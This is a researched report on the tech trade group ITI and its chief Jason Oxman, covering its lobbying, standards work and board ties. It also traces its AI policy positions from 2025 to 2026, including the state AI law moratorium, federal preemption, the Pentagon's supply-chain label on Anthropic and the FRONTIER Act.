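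Accenture's figures allow a rough estimate of ITI's total spending on lobbying. Under American tax law, companies cannot deduct the part of their dues that pays for lobbying, so associations tell their members how large that part is. Accenture put it at $43,750 of its $250,000 in dues, or 17.5 percent. If the same share applied to all of ITI's dues, lobbying would have cost about $3 million in 2024. But the legal definition of lobbying is fairly narrow and leaves out a lot of what a trade association does to influence policy, such as writing general policy papers and holding events.

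ITI also has a small political action committee, a fund that gives money to candidates. By June 30 it had raised $74,363 and spent $63,652 in the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Political Action Committee (Iti Pac)*. Any influence ITI has in Congress probably comes much more from the size of its members than from these donations.

ITI also works outside the United States. Its staff includes a director general for Europe and a country manager for India, according to The Org's *ITI*, a third-party staff chart. In China it works through the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), a separate association in Beijing that also represents the Semiconductor Industry Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. Trade associations set up USITO in 1994 with support from the US Commerce Department. USITO (2026) counts about 40 companies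 as direct members, including Google, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, and runs working groups on subjects such as cybersecurity and standards, where members try to agree on what to ask for.

Besides lobbying, ITI sponsors the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which writes voluntary technical standards for computing. Such standards let a storage drive from one company work with a computer from another. ITI employs the staff who run the committee, and its tax filing for 2023 lists an executive vice president for INCITS with a salary of $287,641.

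A standard can still favor one company's technology over another's, so companies have commercial reasons to take part in standards work. But unlike lobbying, this work requires competitors to agree on something specific enough to build.

### ITIF and Oxman's other boards

People easily confuse ITI with the think tank ITIF, partly because both are in Washington and write about technology policy. ITI speaks for its members, whereas ITIF publishes research and recommendations under its own name and describes itself as independent and nonpartisan.

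ITI and ITIF do have ties. Oxman sits on ITIF's board, and ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists ITI, under the abbreviation ITIC, among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It doesn't give the exact amount, which is probably modest, since ITI reported only $75,000 in grants to all American organizations in the year to November 2024. Several large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, give to ITIF directly, and their money probably matters more to ITIF than ITI's does. An ITIF paper is not a statement of ITI's position, but many of the same companies help to fund both organizations.

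Oxman also serves on the boards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the American Society of Association Executives (ASAE), according to a 2025 profile from Nasscom, India's technology industry association. His ANSI role is closely related to ITI's work because ANSI oversees the American system of voluntary standards, in which INCITS takes part.

ASAE gave ITI a silver award for its advocacy on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States, according to CEO Update's *Jason Oxman, Information Technology Industry Council*. ASAE is in effect a trade association for people who run trade associations. An award from within the profession is weak evidence that ITI got the law passed, particularly when so many other companies and associations also wanted it.

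At ASAE, Oxman chairs the Association Coalition for AI, which promotes the understanding and responsible use of AI within associations rather than representing AI companies.

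## What Oxman has argued for ITI, 2019 to 2026

In Oxman's first years at ITI, the association campaigned for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and in 2023 Lang presented its views on AI to a House committee. In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI action plan, and ITI recommended clear, risk-based rules for it, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light*. A risk-based rule would be stricter for software that helps decide who gets a mortgage than for software that recommends songs. Few people in the AI debate object to that, but they disagree about which uses are risky and who should decide. By mid-2025 Congress was arguing over whether the states should have much say.

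### A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group critical of the plan, described the exceptions as narrow in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). One exempted general laws that apply whether or not anyone uses AI.

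Republicans had put the moratorium into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, everything in such a bill must relate directly to the budget, and a ban on enforcing state laws doesn't obviously do so. The Senate version of June 5 made accepting the ban a condition of receiving certain federal broadband funds. Republicans later described the arrangement as an "optional" $500 million AI program for states, and the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it satisfied the Byrd Rule.

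ITI backed the provision in a statement that didn't mention its ban on enforcing state laws. In the statement, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, ITI supports "$500 million for AI infrastructure" and asks senators to "prioritize the AI provision". Its closest reference to the ban is a request for "a predictable national framework". On the same page, the Consumer Technology Association, where Oxman had worked when it was still CEA, explicitly urged Congress to keep "the 10-year moratorium".

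The committee shortened ITI's statement, so the full version may have been more direct. But ITI probably emphasized infrastructure deliberately, since its members could agree on federal money more easily than on a ban already unpopular in both parties. The distinction mattered little in practice, because the money came with the moratorium.

The opposition included legislators from all fifty states. In a letter to Congress, excerpted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, they pointed out that Congress had gone years without acting on privacy or the harms of social media. They argued that if states also had to wait for Congress on AI, they might wait just as long and would lose some of their existing enforcement in the meantime. The executive committee of the National Conference of State Legislatures, led by Wayne Harper of the Utah Senate, restated its opposition in late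 June (NCSL, 2025). It had warned that the provision put children's privacy and safety at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

State attorneys general, who would have had to stop enforcing the laws, also objected. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican, and Nick Brown of Washington, a Democrat, appeared with senators from their states and parties at a press briefing on June 18, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).

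The provision's supporters replied that states would keep their traditional consumer protection laws, along with any law on privacy or child safety that treated all technologies alike. This answers part of the objection, since a state could still have used its general fraud laws to prosecute someone who committed fraud with a chatbot. But a state that wanted companies to check hiring software for bias before using it would probably have needed a law about that kind of software, the kind of law the moratorium was aimed at.

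On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The Center for Data Innovation's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI". The center belongs to ITIF, on whose board Oxman sits, but it wasn't speaking for ITI.

### One framework instead of fifty

ITI soon became more direct. In October 2025 it told the White House science office that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and it asked for a single federal standard that would override state rules, according to Smith (2025) in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*. That count overstates the number of laws companies have to comply with, because legislators introduce far more bills than they pass. ITI also complained about conflicting federal rules and outdated privacy and copyright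 law. It wanted agencies to revisit the Biden-era voluntary commitments on AI to make them consistent with Trump's action plan.

On December 10, Oxman urged Trump and Congress to set up a "preemptive national framework" so that businesses of every size could build and use AI "without navigating fifty different regulatory regimes", according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

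This is a reasonable concern, especially for small companies. A large developer can pay lawyers to track every state legislature, while a startup that sells the same software nationwide may not be able to. If the state laws differ only in strictness, a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest, though that lets one state set policy for the rest. This won't work if the laws contradict each other. But "fifty" was a warning about the future. That month, Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) took its examples of notable state laws from Colorado, California and Utah.

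Oxman had used similar reasoning in 2018, when he asked for a national charter for financial technology companies. But AI had no established federal regulator to take over from the states, so the new framework's requirements for developers mattered a great deal. Oxman's appeal, as MLex quoted it, makes responsible development the goal but includes no specific duty, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents. ITI's October request for a "risk-based" standard doesn't establish what developers would have to do either.

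ITI's best answer to the state officials is that it wanted a federal standard as well as preemption. If preemption came with a strong federal standard, people would lose little protection. But the provision ITI backed in June 2025 would have stopped state enforcement first and left the federal standard for later. Companies already shielded from state laws would have had less reason to accept a demanding federal standard.

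Trump signed an executive order the day after Oxman's statement, though Trump's staff had almost certainly drafted it before then. The order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025). It also called for the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Oxman had praised the agency 26 years earlier for leaving data services alone. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Oxman still needed Congress to act.

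In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework, asking it to preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticized the framework as thin on details. Oxman's December appeal, as reported, was also thin on details.

### The letter to Pete Hegseth

Less than three months after he asked the federal government to take charge of AI regulation, Oxman objected to its treatment of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had sought limits on the military's use of its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access. In late February, after weeks of argument, Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth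 ordered the Pentagon's suppliers to remove them and declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The government has traditionally used this label only for foreign companies that it suspects of espionage, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. The worry is that a hostile supplier could spy on the military or sabotage its equipment. The label threatened Anthropic's own work for the Pentagon, and defense contractors, which include most of the biggest technology companies, might also have to cut some of their defense-related contracts with Anthropic.

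Oxman wrote to Hegseth on March 4. Freifeld (2026), in *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'*, called the letter the first significant support for Anthropic from the technology industry. Without naming the company, Oxman wrote that ITI was concerned by reports that the department was considering the label "in response to a procurement dispute". Hegseth had already announced his decision, but the Pentagon had not yet formally notified Anthropic, so describing the label as still under consideration left him some room to back down.

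Oxman mainly argued that Hegseth was using the wrong power. He wrote that supply-chain designations are meant for "genuine emergencies", and that the government normally uses them against foreign adversaries. Freifeld reported that Oxman suggested the department keep negotiating or choose another provider through the usual channels. If it thought a private company was a supply-chain risk, he argued, it should work through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which exists to evaluate risks in federal purchasing.

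ITI's members sell the Pentagon products that contain other companies' technology, and he also argued that removing some of those parts would be "a complex endeavor" and that the label could leave the government without the best American products. These practical concerns gave members a reason to care about the dispute even if they had no particular sympathy for Anthropic. By not naming the company, ITI could also defend all contractors without taking a side on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

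Oxman's point about procedure is strong. If the Pentagon dislikes a supplier's terms, it can buy from someone else without interfering with that supplier's other customers. The best reply for the Pentagon is that a company that can restrict how the military uses a tool is a risk to operations wherever it is based, particularly once other contractors have built the tool into their products. That may justify removing the tool from certain systems, but it is a weaker reason for skipping the council that Oxman recommended, which could have assessed that risk.

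Other trade associations complained on the same day. TechNet's *Letter to the President* (2026) objected that the government was treating an American company "as a foreign adversary, rather than an asset". It didn't name Anthropic either, referring only to "a major domestic AI firm".

Despite the appeals, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on March 5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would challenge the decision in court. He also said the Pentagon had committed to the "least restrictive" measures necessary, and he expected Anthropic to keep its nondefense work with its business partners. Republicans in Congress mostly stayed out of the dispute. Senator Mike Rounds, who had supported blocking state AI regulation, told NOTUS he wanted a full briefing before commenting.

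NOTUS described the designation as the largest regulation ever imposed on an American AI company. The preemption that Oxman had asked for in December would have restrained only the states, so it would not have prevented the designation.

### Federal AI policy from June to December 2026

Oxman signed the Hegseth letter as ITI's chief executive. He probably still holds the job in December 2026, since ITI announced Garfield's departure months ahead and would presumably do the same for Oxman's. Flynn, rather than Oxman, gave the fullest account of ITI's AI policy in 2026, in his Senate testimony of June 11.

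Nine days earlier, Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced AI models for national security risks. He had postponed the signing once because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). ITI did not raise this concern publicly. Flynn called the order "a constructive, pro-innovation step" and asked Congress to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and increase its funding. The center, part of the Commerce Department, assesses what the most advanced models can do and develops standards for AI security.

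Flynn was mainly concerned about cybersecurity. New models could find and fix software flaws at extraordinary scale, and he wanted defenders to use these models before attackers did. He asked Congress to renew a 2015 law, due to expire on September 30, that gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. He also wanted action against foreign rivals that copy American models by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

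Most of the legislation he endorsed would help the industry sell or build more, including a program to promote AI exports and an extension of the tax credit for chip factories. He also preferred lasting trade agreements to "ever-changing tariffs". He told senators that AI was "shifting and creating jobs, not replacing them", though he backed several bills to study its effects on work. None of the bills he endorsed, as he described them, would require a developer to test a model or report an accident.

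Flynn didn't mention preemption, although Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had just released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said that the bill would let AI companies "do whatever they want with impunity" while often preventing states from protecting their residents. ITI's view of the draft is unclear. Flynn may have left it out because he was speaking to the banking committee, or because ITI's members hadn't yet agreed on a position.

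The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, specified the duties that Oxman's December appeal had left out. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents and catastrophic risks from their models, including those used only internally. The very largest would have to hire independent, government-licensed organizations to assess their safety measures. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Department could also suspend a model's deployment in an emergency. Whitford (2026) reported that the bill took account of early critics who had accused its sponsors of seeking too much preemption. It is also unclear whether ITI supported the bill. Its position would have helped show how much regulation its members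 would accept in exchange for a national standard.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, consumer and safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding, government-written safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They wanted federal law to be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". This conflicts with ITI's request, because a floor would guarantee everyone a minimum of protection but leave companies with up to fifty sets of additional rules, which was Oxman's original complaint.

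ITI was most specific about export controls. Flynn argued that tracking chips under the Chip Security Act would feed foreign fears that Washington controls American technology. The European Union was already considering a proposal driven by worries about an American "kill switch". Flynn considered such fears unfounded, but they can still reduce sales. He did not estimate the lost sales, so it is hard to weigh them against the benefit of catching smuggled chips. He proposed instead to strengthen the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, by raising its budget by $215 million, or about 90 percent.

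Flynn wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Companies in allied countries could sell machines to China that their American competitors could not, and he asked Washington to work with those allies on common restrictions. Yet in September ITI opposed the MATCH Act, which has much the same aim, most likely because it preferred diplomacy to pressure written into law. Flynn had warned Congress against laws that would fix the details of export controls for years at a time.

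Flynn's testimony covers attackers who misuse AI and rivals who copy it. It doesn't discuss models that escape their developers' control, which the groups behind the September letter considered a potentially catastrophic danger. They wrote after a summer of AI incidents that Flynn could not have known about in June. As the press reported them, Oxman's December appeal concerns the burden of many rules, and the Hegseth letter concerns how to properly handle a contract dispute. Oxman's own view of catastrophic risk is unclear.

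ITI turned to the subject after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. On December 7, ITI (2026) outlined a federal safety framework for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It called this "a unified regulatory approach" for a new Congress with AI at the top of its agenda. "Unified" probably means that federal rules would preempt, or replace, state ones, as ITI had asked since 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by December the industry had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, and that Congress was instead considering a floor, a federal minimum that states could exceed. It named Matt Schruers, who heads a different trade association, as the leader of the industry's side.
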